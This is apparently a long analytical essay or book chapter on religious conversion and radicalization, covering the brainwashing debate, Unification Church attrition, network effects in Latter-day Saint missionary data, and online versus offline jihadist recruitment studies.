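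The dispute was partly over what "brainwashing" meant. The sociologist David Bromley, whom Kent and Lindquist quote, complained that writers used the word for a group's structure, the process its members went through, its leaders' intentions and the resulting state of mind. A group may run a brainwashing programme and fail to change most of the people in it, as the Chinese prisons did. Barker measured the results of the workshops, so her findings count against the claim that most guests were brainwashed. They don't settle whether the organizers were trying to manipulate guests, and the evidence that the organizers withheld information suggests that they sometimes were.

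Anthony and Robbins raised another objection to extending the idea from prisons to churches. They argued that its supporters treated psychological pressure as fully equivalent to physical constraint. The psychologist Margaret Singer and five colleagues set out the case against cults in the *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986). A board of the American Psychological Association rejected the report in May 1987.

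### Exit costs

Zablocki agreed that brainwashing did not explain why people joined, but he thought it might help explain why some of them found it so hard to leave. His *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) develops this argument and treats brainwashing as only one of several things that can raise the cost of leaving a religious community. Kent and Lindquist report that the sociologist Janja Lalich, who had spent years in a political cult, similarly wrote that groups do not typically use brainwashing during introduction and recruitment. If this is right, a count of workshop guests was not a good test for brainwashing.

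Zablocki defines exit costs as the costs a person expects to bear by leaving, and suggests measuring them by the bribe it would take to get the person to leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would leave only for $1,000,000. Many of these costs are ordinary. Newcombe, in *Lessons from Cults and Sectarian Groups*, mentions members who have lost touch with all their friends outside the group, given it their money, and come to depend on it for work and housing. Even a member who had stopped believing might stay for these reasons.

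Zablocki argues that some groups make leaving even harder by putting members through a process much like the one Lifton described. In the first phase, the group strips away a member's old identity by associating former convictions with guilt or confusion and breaking former relationships. In the second, the member begins to imitate the group's convictions and depend on it for comfort. The third is a symbolic death and rebirth, after which the member takes pride in the new convictions as their own. Throughout, the group demands repeated confessions and alternates between giving and withholding love.

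In this account, the member comes to accept whatever the leader currently teaches and, at the same time, to depend on belonging to the group for self-esteem, and each change reinforces the other. Giving up old convictions is painful, and those who have already done so seem best able to comfort the member. Zablocki holds that directly attacking people's convictions usually hardens those convictions, so a group has to undermine their picture of themselves first. Such a process would go much deeper than the written attacks on equality that changed people's questionnaire answers.

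The result is what Zablocki calls a deployable agent, someone who obeys the leader even when nobody is watching. A convert might criticize a leader who betrayed the new outlook, whereas a deployable agent gives up one strongly held belief for another when the leader does. Zablocki suggests that an observer could tell the two apart when a group's doctrine is changing. If members sincerely agree with the leader, some should change their minds before the leader and some after, but if they are merely obedient, the leader should always change first and the members soon afterwards. The same test could help show whether a politician shares an adviser's values or has come to defer to the adviser.

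Anthony objected most persistently that any theory of brainwashing assumes the destruction of free will, which nobody can observe. Zablocki answers by comparing cult members with battered wives, who often stay because they overestimate how hard leaving would be. Some overcome their fears and leave anyway, so they have not lost their free will. This is a good answer, because a person can expect an action to be very hard and still be able to choose it.

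Zablocki has more trouble with the objection that nobody can distinguish the results of brainwashing from ordinary commitment. He points out that observers can record whether a group puts its members through the three phases, whatever they call the process. But he infers the rise in exit costs from members' panic at the thought of losing the group. A happily married person might also panic at the thought of losing their spouse, and refuse a very large bribe to leave. High exit costs show that a person is strongly attached, but not how the attachment arose. To show that the process caused it, researchers would have to compare members who had been through the phases with similar members of the same group who had not.

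The high rate of departure is also a problem for a theory about how groups keep members. If the Unification Church used this process on its converts, it evidently failed with most of them. Zablocki can reply that he set out to explain only how some ordinary members become deployable agents, and that not every group with a charismatic leader tries to produce them. That limits the theory to a committed minority, for whom it remains plausible.

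### A longer and harsher immersion

Barker later studied one such case. *In God's Name* describes a woman she calls Amy, whom she had known for ten years and who had gone to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. Amy came from a privileged family but found her father overbearing. In the 1970s she answered an advertisement for yoga classes, and was pleased to find that the movement behind them also ran schools for orphans and provided disaster relief. She took more classes and eventually moved in.

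The movement detached Amy from her family and former friends until she believed she had nowhere else to go. It also prevented close friendships between members. They had to be celibate, and if two of them seemed too attached, the leaders might send them to different parts of the world. When Amy expressed doubts, the leaders told her to stop intellectualizing and surrender more completely. Fasting and lack of sleep weakened her. At a training centre in a remote part of South America, a trainer humiliated and sexually abused her under the pretext of teaching detachment, and she became numb. Throughout this time, she feared failing the examinations for the next stage of enlightenment.

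Amy's strongest tie was to the movement's guru. She believed he spoke to her in her dreams, although he almost certainly did not know she existed. "At that time I'd have followed anyone who gave me attention," she told Barker. An emotional bond can evidently develop without the other person giving anything in return, so it is reasonable to expect that people could form one with an AI companion, which answers them.

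Barker came to think that social pressures had controlled Amy's mind to "an almost irresistible and irreversible degree." Kent and Lindquist treat this as a concession that may settle the dispute over brainwashing and free will. It is less of a reversal than they suggest, because Barker had never denied that groups influence people strongly, and she rejected the idea that anyone had turned Amy into a brainwashed zombie at the press of a button. Amy changed gradually, through more isolation, exhaustion and fear than a weekend workshop could have produced. Even then, the change was not permanent, since Barker describes the older Amy as a mature and exemplary citizen. One case cannot show how often such treatment succeeds, but it suggests that the results of a short workshop are a poor guide to what years of control can do.

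### What people kept after they left

The Unification Church lost members almost as fast as it gained them. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, listeners, including the chair of an anti-cult group, protested that they knew of hundreds. She explained that hundreds might well have joined, but most had left. In *The Unification Church* (2018), Barker writes that the church did not acknowledge how often converts left, while its opponents insisted that members could not escape without deprogramming. Both therefore led the public to overestimate its size.

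The church was not much better at keeping the children of its members. About 25 years after her first study, Barker found that the vast majority of the first group to grow up in the movement had left it. They had been immersed in their parents' religion since birth, so long immersion does not guarantee lasting commitment. But they had not given up an earlier outlook to join, so their departure is weaker evidence of how long conversions last.

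The departure rate may not show how many converts returned to their old values. In Galanter's follow-up of 66 former members, *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), most still felt a notable loyalty to the church and its beliefs an average of 3.8 years after leaving. Twenty-three former members, or 36%, said they had suffered serious emotional problems after leaving, but the group had apparently settled into stable lives by the time of the study. A person can evidently leave because the work is exhausting or a marriage has failed, and still believe much of what the group taught.

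Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, notes that most of Galanter's studies of the church had almost complete cooperation, whereas another team sent questionnaires to 100 current members of cultic groups and received no replies. He doubts that people who respond with a group's official approval are reliable, and he suspects that researchers are least likely to find the most distressed former members. If so, the 66 may have been happier and more loyal than most people who left.

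The way people left also affected what they said about the church. The deprogrammed members in Galanter's study had more negative views than the others, and had themselves coerced other members into leaving. Barker reports that several researchers found the same contrast, with people who had left voluntarily much less inclined to condemn their movements. She thinks this partly explains why supporters of the brainwashing thesis, who relied heavily on deprogrammed members, had such a negative view of the groups. Barker also found that converts whose parents had them kidnapped for deprogramming frequently went back to their movement, more fanatical and less willing to trust their parents. Many of them would probably have left anyway if their parents had waited.

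Most of the former members Galanter studied kept much of their belief for years, but in Lofland and Stark's study, the student who left the group for his wife's sake lost his belief within months. He had never fully joined, which may explain the difference. The evidence is too limited to separate the effect of time spent in a group from the effect of the people a former member returns to.

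## Latter-day Saint missionaries and the effect of knowing a member

Most of the evidence that friends draw people into a religion comes from those who joined, so it cannot show how many friends of members declined. Stark later obtained records that came closer to showing this. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members most outsiders call Mormons, sends out thousands of young missionaries and records their results. Stark recalls in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* that Armand Mauss, a sociologist and church member, gave him data on many contacts between missionaries and outsiders.

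### From the doorstep to a friend's living room

In *Networks of Faith*, Stark and Bainbridge (1980) used data on all missionaries in Washington State in 1976 and 1977. They grouped the missionaries' contacts by how much a Mormon friend or relative had taken part. The sociologist Everton (2013) reproduces their results in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?*

| How the missionaries met the person | Share of contacts that led to joining |
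|---|---|
| Door-to-door call, with no Mormon friend or relative involved | 0.1% |
| Referral from a Mormon whom the missionaries did not name | 7% |
| Referral from a Mormon whom the missionaries named | 8% |
| Appointment that a Mormon friend or relative set up | 34% |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | 50% |

The missionaries offered the same religion in every case, but their success rate in a friend's home was 500 times their rate on the doorstep. Stark and Bainbridge concluded that ordinary members did most of the recruiting, by making friends outside the church. An article in the church's official magazine advised members to build close personal ties first, playing down or avoiding religion as they did so, and to mention only later that they were Mormons. The article was recommending the order that Lofland and Stark had observed in the Unification Church, where friendship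 came before belief.

Calling on strangers can still be worthwhile, because a church that recruits only among its members' friends eventually runs out of people to recruit. Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* maps who knew whom among the first Latter-day Saints in the 1830s. Most belonged to a few family clusters. But Parley Pratt, who had known no members before he converted, linked the church to Sidney Rigdon, a preacher in Ohio. Rigdon then brought in more than 100 of his congregation, according to Stark's *The Basis of Mormon Success* (1998). It would have taken a great many doorstep calls to recruit that many people, although Rigdon had just broken with his own denomination and may have been unusually open to a new one.

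### The same pattern in other movements

In *Social Networks and Social Movements*, Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) compared studies of several religious and secular movements. In the figures that Everton reproduces, friends, acquaintances and relatives recruited 90% of volunteers for the March of Dimes, a health charity, and 91% of members of an anti-abortion group. The share was between 92% and 100% in three studies of Sokagakkai, a Japanese Buddhist movement. It was lower among Pentecostals (79%), evangelicals (74%) and Catholic Pentecostals (59%).

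Only Hare Krishna differed, with 3%. Its members had to cut their ties to outsiders, so they recruited in public places instead of inviting friends. The high shares in the other movements, such as the 82% among Snow and Phillips's Buddhists, may likewise partly reflect whom members found it easiest to invite. China may be another exception. Everton's *Networks and Religion* cites research suggesting that illegal house churches there recruit many people from outside their networks, but also a survey in which 90% of rural Christians had first met the religion through someone they knew.

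The Washington data are better evidence because they include people who refused. However, they include refusals unevenly.

### How much of the difference could selection explain?

The doorstep rate counts everyone who shut the door, but the rate for friends' homes leaves out everyone who turned down the invitation. Suppose a member invites 20 friends to meet the missionaries, one accepts, and that guest has an even chance of joining. The success rate is then 50% of guests but only 2.5% of the friends invited, which is 25 times the doorstep rate rather than 500 times.

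A fairer comparison would also leave out the strangers who refused to listen. The Washington figures do not separate them, but *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?* (Poulsen, 2026) reports how many strangers agreed to lessons in a southern Brazil mission in 2011. There, 100 extra contacts with strangers produced about 3.5 people who took a first lesson and agreed to another. On average, the missionaries found 37 such people for every baptism. Together, these rates imply about one baptism per 1,000 contacts, which is very close to the rate in Washington 35 years earlier. If people in Washington agreed to lessons about as often as people in Brazil, then roughly 2.8% of those who agreed went on to join. Guests in friends' homes would have joined at about 18 times that rate. This is a rough estimate, since some of the Brazilians who took lessons had not come from cold calls.

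Guests in a friend's home were probably also keener than strangers who had merely agreed to another lesson. To see how much this could matter, assume that:

- some people are already seriously interested before the missionaries meet them;
- 60% of these people join after lessons, whether or not a friend is present; and
- nobody else joins.

On these assumptions, one in 600 people whom missionaries met on the doorstep was seriously interested, because 60% of one in 600 is 0.1%. The table shows what selection alone would produce in friends' homes.

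| Guests who were already seriously interested | Success rate from selection alone | Multiple of the doorstep rate | Further increase needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 6 | 50% | 500 | None |
| 1 in 2 | 30% | 300 | 1.7-fold |
| 1 in 4 | 15% | 150 | 3.3-fold |
| 1 in 10 | 6% | 60 | 8.3-fold |

Selection could therefore account for the whole difference if five in six guests had already been seriously interested. The 60% success rate among interested people is invented, but any rate of 50% or more could produce the same result with a suitable share of interested guests. If only half the guests had been interested, the friend's presence would only have had to raise the success rate from 30% to 50%.

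Many guests may already have been interested, since Stark writes that missionaries often come in once Mormon friends or relatives have brought a person to a "serious level of interest." But in that case the friends had helped create the interest, perhaps over months of dinners and favours. The friendship would then have mattered a great deal, even though the success rate in the friend's home is a poor measure of its effect.

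The referrals give a better indication of how much a friend's involvement matters. When missionaries did not name the member who had referred someone, that person had no reason to listen for the member's sake, yet 7% joined, which is 70 times the doorstep rate. Much of that difference is probably selection, since members presumably referred people they thought promising, though some of these people may already have warmed to the church through the friend. Naming the member raised the rate only to 8%. Among people who accepted a member's invitation, the rate was 50%, about seven times the rate when the member was not named. A friend's open involvement explains roughly that sevenfold increase at most, and selection probably accounts for some of it too, because accepting an invitation shows more interest than having one's name passed on.

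### Lessons with a member in the room

Poulsen's study comes closer to isolating the effect of a member's presence. Poulsen had served in the Brazilian mission and used its weekly reports, which covered 233 missionaries. The reports recorded how many lessons each pair taught with and without a local member present, and how many people they baptized. Poulsen compared weeks while holding constant the area, the time of year and the individual missionaries, so a friendly town or a gifted missionary should not distort the result.

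A hundred extra lessons with a member present were associated with 1.58 more baptisms the following week, compared with 0.86 for a hundred without one, a ratio of 1.8. For attendance at Sunday services, the ratio was 2.6. These ratios are much smaller than those from Washington, and are more believable estimates of what a member's presence adds, because everyone in the comparison was already taking lessons.

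These estimates may still be too high. Poulsen notes that missionaries may work harder to bring a member along when they think someone is likely to accept baptism. An attempt to correct for this used local rainfall, which might have changed the missionaries' activities for reasons unrelated to anyone's interest. It failed because rainfall turned out not to affect those activities. The reports also gave only weekly totals, so Poulsen could not follow any one person from the first lesson to baptism.

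Extra referrals from members did not lead to more baptisms in Brazil, although in Washington people whom members had referred joined far more often than strangers. The studies measured different things. Stark and Bainbridge recorded what happened to the people referred, while Poulsen asked whether a pair of missionaries baptized more people after receiving more names. The missionaries followed up only about one in four of the extra names within two weeks, and doing so may have taken time from their other work.

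Poulsen infers that making new friends in a congregation matters more than already knowing a member. This fits the lesson results, since the member who came along was often meeting the person for the first time, but without data on individuals it is still a guess. Some missionaries also seem to be much better at this work than others, however many lessons they teach. Differences between missionaries accounted for 39% of the variation in baptisms that Poulsen's model could explain, against 16% for everything they recorded doing.

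### Men in Caracas who did not convert

The sociologist David Smilde spent three years in poor neighbourhoods of Caracas, observing and interviewing men who had become evangelical Protestants and men who had not. Lilley contrasts two of these men in a review of *Reason to Believe*, Smilde's 2007 book on the study. Jorge used and sold drugs and robbed people until he converted. Five years later he was selling cleaning products and was active in his church. Aurelio gambled and was estranged from his partner. He had plenty of opportunities to convert but never did.

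Smilde found that whether the men converted depended largely on their families. Men converted when they had evangelical relatives whose example inspired them, and when distance or conflict had weakened their ties to Catholic relatives. Those who lived with non-evangelical relatives, and could turn to them in trouble, seldom converted. This is some of the best evidence on outside ties, because it includes men who had similar problems and had heard the same message but did not convert. Selection is also a less likely explanation here, because people do not choose their brothers and cousins as they choose their friends.

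But Smilde did not think the men were simply conforming to the people around them. According to the abstract of a 2005 article on Tulane University's *David Smilde* page, a tie often influenced a convert even when the two people had little or no direct contact and the convert had little motive to conform. A relative who had given up drink might have shown him that it could be done. Personal troubles also led to conversion independently of ties, and a small number of men clearly chose which networks to belong to. For these men, the wish to change may have come before the tie.

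Smilde found that the men had turned to the church to beat an addiction, mend a marriage or escape violence, not for the religious reasons he had expected. A man who has always wanted to look after his family, and joins a church to help him stop drinking, has found a new means to something he already valued. He may later come to value serving God for its own sake, but the family ties that brought him to the church would explain only the beginning of that change.

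### Joining a church and changing values

Missionary records count people who joined, but membership is a poor guide to whether someone lives by the church's values. In American surveys from 1972 to 1994 that Stark analysed, 430 people called themselves Latter-day Saints, but 191 of them attended church less than once a week. Of these 191, a third smoked and 59% drank alcohol, both of which the church condemns. Among those who attended at least weekly, none smoked and only 6% drank. The surveys included people born into the church as well as converts, so they do not show how many converts lapsed.

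Many converts also had little to give up. Stark argues that people prefer to keep the religious learning they already have. A Christian who becomes a Latter-day Saint keeps the Bible and adds the Book of Mormon, while one who joins Hare Krishna has to replace the Bible with the Bhagavad Gita. In Stark's account, converts come overwhelmingly from people with no religious commitment or only a nominal one, and those who switch tend to choose a church much like the one they grew up in. Greil and Rudy likewise thought that joining the Mormons changed most recruits' outlook only modestly.

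The evangelicals in the 1980 comparison probably changed even less. The 74% figure for recruitment through friends and relatives came from the sociologists Reginald Bibby and Merlin Brinkerhoff. Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004) reports that they also found most converts to conservative churches had come from other such churches, a pattern they called a "circulation of the saints." Friends and relatives were evidently bringing people into congregations that already shared most of their values.

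Some Mormon converts did change more than this. The church expects its members to give it a tenth of their income and much of their free time, and a nominal Christian who starts to do so has put religion above things that used to come first. That counts as a change of deep values even if hardly any of the convert's beliefs are new. But most converts do not seem to change this much. The Pew Research Center found that converts to Mormonism were less likely than lifelong members to attend church regularly or to believe that theirs was the one true faith. It found no other religion in which lifelong members were significantly more committed than converts on any of its measures.

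Ties can also keep people in a group regardless of what they now believe. Stark and Bainbridge studied a small group that expected the world to end soon. Everton reports that only 14% of the leaders' close relatives left early, compared with two thirds of the members who had no relatives in the group. The relatives may have believed more firmly, but leaving would also have meant giving up their families.

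Of the movements that Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson compared, Hare Krishna probably required the greatest change in what its members lived for, and it recruited 97% of them outside their existing networks. These recruits formed emotional bonds with members after meeting the movement. Existing friendships seem effective for recruiting people into groups whose values they already largely share. When people took on very different values, the friendships that mattered were often new ones with believers, strengthened by daily contact.

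## Recruitment into jihadist groups, in person and online

People who join a jihadist group risk prison or death, which is more than nearly all converts to a church risk. If personal ties matter here too, they can influence people even when the new outlook is dangerous and widely condemned. Many recent recruits also encountered the movement online, so their cases help show whether the people who influence a convert have to be physically present.

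### Sageman's groups of friends

Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA case officer, collected biographical data on 172 participants in the global jihad, the violent movement that includes al-Qaeda. He found that poverty, past mental illness, criminal records and brainwashing had little to do with the participants' militancy, according to Penn Press' *Sageman's Deadly "Bunch of Guys"*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding Terror Networks* describes his 2004 book of the same name as the first social explanation of the movement.

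Most of the 172 joined in small groups of friends and relatives, and the friendships often came before any interest in jihad. Friends who felt out of place in society supported each other, took up a new faith together and then looked for a way into the movement. In the Unification Church, by contrast, newcomers usually befriended someone who already believed. When a whole group of friends changes together, the people who might have held one of them back are changing too.

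Sageman used whatever material was available on each person, which limits what his data can show. Police, courts and journalists are most interested in leaders and attackers. Investigators also find suspects partly by tracing their friends, so people with few ties are probably under-represented. As in the early studies of converts, many accounts of why people joined were given afterwards, and the data leave out the friends who stayed at home.

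### What needs and narratives add

Friendship alone cannot explain why one group of friends takes up jihad and another takes up football. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues therefore consider needs and narratives as well as social networks.

The need is for personal significance, the wish to matter. In *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues treat this need as a major force that can drive people to violent extremism, especially after a humiliation or other loss of standing. The narrative is the claim that a person can gain significance by serving a particular cause, and that violence is the proper way to serve it. The network is the people who already accept the narrative and make it familiar and believable to a newcomer.

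A purely social explanation predicts that friends will end up thinking alike, but not what they will think. The narrative supplies those beliefs, including whom to fight and why killing them is permitted. The need helps explain why one person joins while another with the same friends does not, and why some people look for a group before they know anyone in it.

Kruglanski and Webber, in *The Psychology of Radicalization*, describe radicalization as extreme commitment to one goal at the expense of other goals and concerns. This amounts to a change in how a person ranks their values. A young man may still care about his mother, his job and his faith, but he now gives up his mother and his job for his faith.

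The need for significance is the weak point, because almost everyone wants to matter and has been humiliated at some point. A researcher who looks for a humiliation in a terrorist's past will usually find one. Tension in Lofland and Stark's model has the same problem. Also, if a recruit wanted significance all along, jihad may be only a new means to it. The cause has become a deep value if the recruit would keep serving it even when that brought contempt or obscurity.

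### Experiments on values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists call a value sacred if a person refuses to give it up for material gain. Sacred values resemble deep values, although a person gives up nothing by refusing an imaginary bargain.

*Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether social exclusion makes ordinary values more like sacred ones. The researchers surveyed 535 Moroccan men in and around Barcelona. Half of the men (267) said they were willing to protest violently, give money to a militant group, join one, or fight and die on their own to defend values that jihadist groups advocate. Thirty-eight of these men, with an average age of 19, agreed to a brain scan.

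The researchers first offered each man imaginary bargains, such as better economic conditions for his community in return for giving up a position on the veiling of women or caricatures of the Prophet. They selected six values he refused to trade and six he would trade. He then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing he was to fight and die for each value.

Next, each man played a computer game for about two minutes, tossing a ball with three players who had Spanish names and faces. He believed they were real people, but the computer controlled them. Half of the men received the ball in a third of the throws, while the others received it only twice in 30. Then all the men rated the values again, this time in the scanner.

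Before the game, the men rated their willingness to fight and die at an average of 4.7 for their sacred values and 3.3 for values they were prepared to trade. After it, the excluded men were more willing to fight and die for the tradable values, but their ratings for sacred values did not show this increase. Neither did the ratings of the men who had received their share of throws. In the excluded men, a brain region that earlier research had linked to sacred values and to following rules also responded more similarly to the two kinds of value.

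However, the experiment did not show that exclusion made any value sacred. After the scan, the researchers again offered bargains for the six values each man had been prepared to trade. The excluded men refused to trade an average of 1.5 of the six and the other men 1.25, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only 27 men provided this measure, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Men in both groups refused some bargains they had accepted earlier in the same session, perhaps because the measure is unreliable or because thinking about dying for something makes people less willing to trade it.

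Exclusion made the men readier to defend positions already familiar in their community, but it gave them no new values. The researchers had chosen them because they expressed support for violence. Pretus and colleagues suggest that exclusion in daily life might have larger effects than a two-minute game, which is plausible but would need a longer study to test.

*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (Hamid, Pretus and colleagues, 2019) describes a related experiment in which men were influenced by their own community. The researchers scanned the brains of 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, the militant group that carried out the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. Each man saw his own rating of how willing he was to fight and die for a value, then a false average for Barcelona's Pakistani community. When the false average was two points below his own rating, he tended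 to give a lower rating afterwards. This happened as much with sacred values as with others, even though the men reported more outrage at low community ratings when the value was sacred.

Six months later the researchers reached 18 of the men, and almost every value they had held sacred was still sacred to them. The apparent opinion of their peers had changed what the men said they would do for a value, but there was no sign that it had changed the value itself. No peers were present when this happened, and the men saw only a number on a screen and a label identifying whose opinion it was. An AI adviser could have a similar effect when it tells a minister what colleagues or voters think, whether or not the report is accurate.

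Neither experiment measured behaviour, and a single session is very different from months among believers. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review, describes some evidence on longer periods from 35 Spanish prisons. Convicted jihadists rated themselves as just as closely bound to their group and their main value as they had been at sentencing, on average more than four and a half years earlier. Members of violent gangs had become less attached to both, although the prisons had separated both jihadists and gang members from their fellow members. This suggests that an established deep value can survive the loss of daily contact with people who share it, at least by prisoners' own accounts.

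### How many radicalized online

The radicalization of the 2004 Madrid and 2005 London bombers could still be explained with almost no reference to the internet. Neumann (2026) recalls in *The New Grey Zone* that Sageman and other prominent scholars considered online radicalization overblown and thought that radicalization required face-to-face contact among friends, in prisons or in mosques.

For attackers, this was still largely true a decade later. Hamid and Ariza (2022), in *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, traced 439 people who carried out or plotted jihadist attacks in eight Western countries between 2014 and the start of 2021. They classified 54% as having radicalized mostly offline and 18% mostly online. Most of the rest had radicalized both ways or left too little evidence to classify. Those who radicalized mostly offline completed their attacks more often than those who radicalized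 mostly online (29% against 12%) and killed far more people (370 against 7).

Recruits also clustered geographically. Brussels has 17% of Belgium's population but produced 45% of the Belgians who went to fight abroad, most of them from a few neighbourhoods. They would probably have been spread more evenly if most had been recruited online. Neighbours also share poverty and grievances, so clustering alone doesn't prove that personal ties mattered, but Hamid and Ariza found that friends or relatives played a significant part in 45% of the foreign fighters' cases.

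Hamid and Ariza used the category "mostly online" for people who had been in touch with like-minded users or a recruiter on apps such as Telegram. Only eight people, or 2% of the total, had no known social contact and had apparently radicalized by consuming propaganda. That number may be too low, because the researchers counted someone only if the authorities had publicly described the case that way. Even so, about ten times as many people had radicalized mostly online with other people's help. Radicalization evidently almost always required a relationship with another person, though that person did not have to be physically present.

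The American evidence points to a mix of online and offline contact. *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* (Whittaker, 2021) examined 231 people and found that they used the internet heavily, both to meet others who shared their ideology and to learn how to carry out their plans. There was little sign that these contacts replaced offline ones. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, warns that scholars who study only online platforms are likely to overrate the internet's role because they see people's messages but not their in-person contact with relatives and others.

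Radicalization in Britain then moved increasingly online. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022), in *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, used confidential risk assessments of 437 convicted extremists in England and Wales, most of them Islamists. Of those sentenced before 2007, 8% had radicalized at least partly online. The share rose to 79% for 2013–15 and 92% for 2019–21, when people who had radicalized primarily online became the largest group for the first time. Only 64 people were sentenced in that last period, and some of them had lived through pandemic lockdowns, so Kenyon (2023), in *The Internet and Radicalisation Pathways*, accepts that mixed online and in-person radicalization may become the most common route again.

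In *Terrorist recruitment now happens mainly online*, Binder and Baker-Beall describe the newer offenders as having radicalized without any offline interactions. But in the original report, 85% of the 108 people classed as primarily online had no offline connection with other extremists in the context of their offence, so about one in seven had such a connection.

### Were online recruits as committed?

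Prison psychologists and probation officers rated each offender's engagement with the cause and their intent and capability to commit violence. The table compares the three groups on these ratings and on what they did.

| | Primarily online | Online and offline | Primarily offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the group or cause | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
| Intent to commit extremist violence | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
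| Capability | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Attack plots that reached the execution stage | 29% | 39% | 66% |
| Attack plots completed | 18% | 22% | 58% |
| Later convicted of another terrorism offence | 3% | 10% | 2% |

People who had radicalized primarily online resemble Lofland and Stark's verbal converts, who professed the belief but did little for it. Among this online group, 57% had committed their offence entirely online, most often by spreading terrorist material or encouraging others to act. People influenced both online and in person were the most committed, which suggests that the two influences reinforce each other.

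There are other possible explanations. A person can be convicted for possessing or sharing a document, so courts probably see many online offenders whose commitment was never very strong. People who are already committed may also be more likely to meet other extremists in person, so the meetings may be partly a result of the commitment. The figures on plots are even weaker evidence of commitment. Only about 17 of the online group were attackers, so 18% amounts to three people, and the police or security services stopped every plot in this group that failed. Online plotters were more likely to announce their intentions, and several in Hamid and Ariza's data had unknowingly asked an informant or undercover agent for help, so they may have been just as willing to kill but easier to catch.

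More recent evidence suggests that the move online has continued. Neumann writes that both jihadists and right-wing extremists in Europe increasingly radicalize without any meaningful offline contact with extremists. He argues that people who grew up with the internet do not find online relationships less authentic or trustworthy than offline ones. They can also immerse themselves at any hour, whereas earlier recruits might have attended a meeting once or twice a week. Online contact thus gives them the intensive interaction that converts once had to move house to get.

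Recruits are also younger. Cook reports that a third of terror suspects arrested in the EU the previous year were under 18 (*A third of terror suspects arrested in the EU last year*, 2026). In Hamid and Ariza's data, minors were more than twice as likely as adults to have radicalized online (38% against 15%), although a family member had drawn in half of the minors who radicalized offline.

The claim that radicalization has become much faster is less certain. Trindade Pereira (2026), citing the Global Terrorism Index, reports that radicalization once took months or years and can now take weeks or days. Neumann heard much the same from police and intelligence officers from six European countries, but he points out that no sound study has measured how the time it takes has changed. If recruits now act sooner, they may be acting before their values have changed very much.

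### Lone attackers

Since the late 2010s, lone attackers have carried out most terrorist attacks in Europe, and in several years of this decade they carried out nearly all the major completed attacks in the European Union. People who attack alone may still have been radicalized through personal ties, so these figures are not strong evidence that such ties are unimportant.

Hamid and Ariza found that attackers who had radicalized offline and acted alone were the most successful, completing 60% of their attacks, compared with 19% for those who had radicalized offline and attacked in groups. Of these lone attackers, 35% had friends or relatives who were also radicalized. Some had practical reasons not to involve their friends, since the police might already be watching any additional plotter. Jihadist organizations have also encouraged supporters to act without permission or direct help, and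 some have provided online mentors to advise them.

Neumann cites a study by Emily Corner and Paul Gill in which lone attackers were more than 13 times as likely as members of terrorist groups to have identifiable mental health problems. In England and Wales, assessors recorded mental health problems, autism or similar conditions, or personality disorders in 42% of the people who had radicalized primarily online, compared with a third of the whole sample. Sageman found that mental illness explained little, but he studied people whom a group had accepted. A group may turn away someone who seems unstable, while almost anyone can use a website or chat channel. The great majority of people with these conditions never become violent, and the conditions alone do not explain why anyone does.

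### Violence without firm beliefs, and beliefs without violence

Some people who commit extremist offences have no settled extremist outlook. From an initial sample of 490 people convicted of such offences, Kenyon and colleagues excluded 40 who did not appear to have been radicalized extremists before they entered custody. Neumann describes attackers who combine fragments of rival ideologies with personal grievances, sometimes mixing ideas from the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hamas while ignoring their differences. Earlier jihadists typically adopted a strict form of Islam before they accepted violence, but some younger recruits now accept violence without taking that first step.

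Europol, the EU's police agency, similarly believes that violence has become a way for a significant number of perpetrators to gain identity, recognition and belonging (Counter-IED Report's *Europol*, 2026). This fits Kruglanski's account of the need to matter, but it gives the narrative only a small role. A teenager who attacks a stranger to impress an online group may have changed very few deep values, however extreme the act.

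Far more people hold extremist views than act on them. In the Barcelona survey, 95 of the 535 men said they were willing to fight and die on their own for values that jihadist groups promote, and 132 said they would join a militant group. The researchers had approached them in the street, in neighbourhoods they considered vulnerable to recruitment. By comparison, police in 21 EU countries arrested 486 terrorism suspects in one year, 71% of them for jihadist offences, according to World Border Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators*. Europol counted 45 attacks, including those that failed or that police prevented. There would be many more if even a small fraction of the people across Europe who expressed such willingness acted on it.

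Some of the men in Barcelona may have been boasting, or may have meant only that the cause was just. Others may have been sincere but lacked a weapon or an accomplice, or had too much to lose. Gill argues that the authorities should look at people's behaviour, intentions and capabilities as well as their beliefs. Former violent extremists show a similar gap between belief and action. Hamid and colleagues cite research suggesting that they rarely give up their beliefs and more often lose the motivation to fight for them. Such a person may never break the law again, but would still want the same kind of state and might work for it by other means.

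## Leaving the Westboro Baptist Church after conversations on Twitter

Megan Phelps-Roper gave up both her beliefs and the conduct that followed from them. In November 2012, aged 26, she left the Westboro Baptist Church in Topeka, Kansas, whose members picket soldiers' funerals with signs thanking God for the deaths. Nearly everyone she loved belonged to the church. The critics who helped change her mind lived far away, and she knew them mostly through typed messages. Her case suggests that deep values can change without physical immersion in a new community, even against the influence of family.

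The fullest account of how Megan Phelps-Roper left the church is the journalist Adrian Chen's *Unfollow* (2015), which drew on long interviews and on her old tweets, which she had chosen not to delete. She had also kept her emails, as Chen explains in Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday! Adrian Chen and “Unfollow”*. These records show how her tone and friendships changed at the time. The evidence for what she privately thought is mainly her own memory.

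### A church that was also a family

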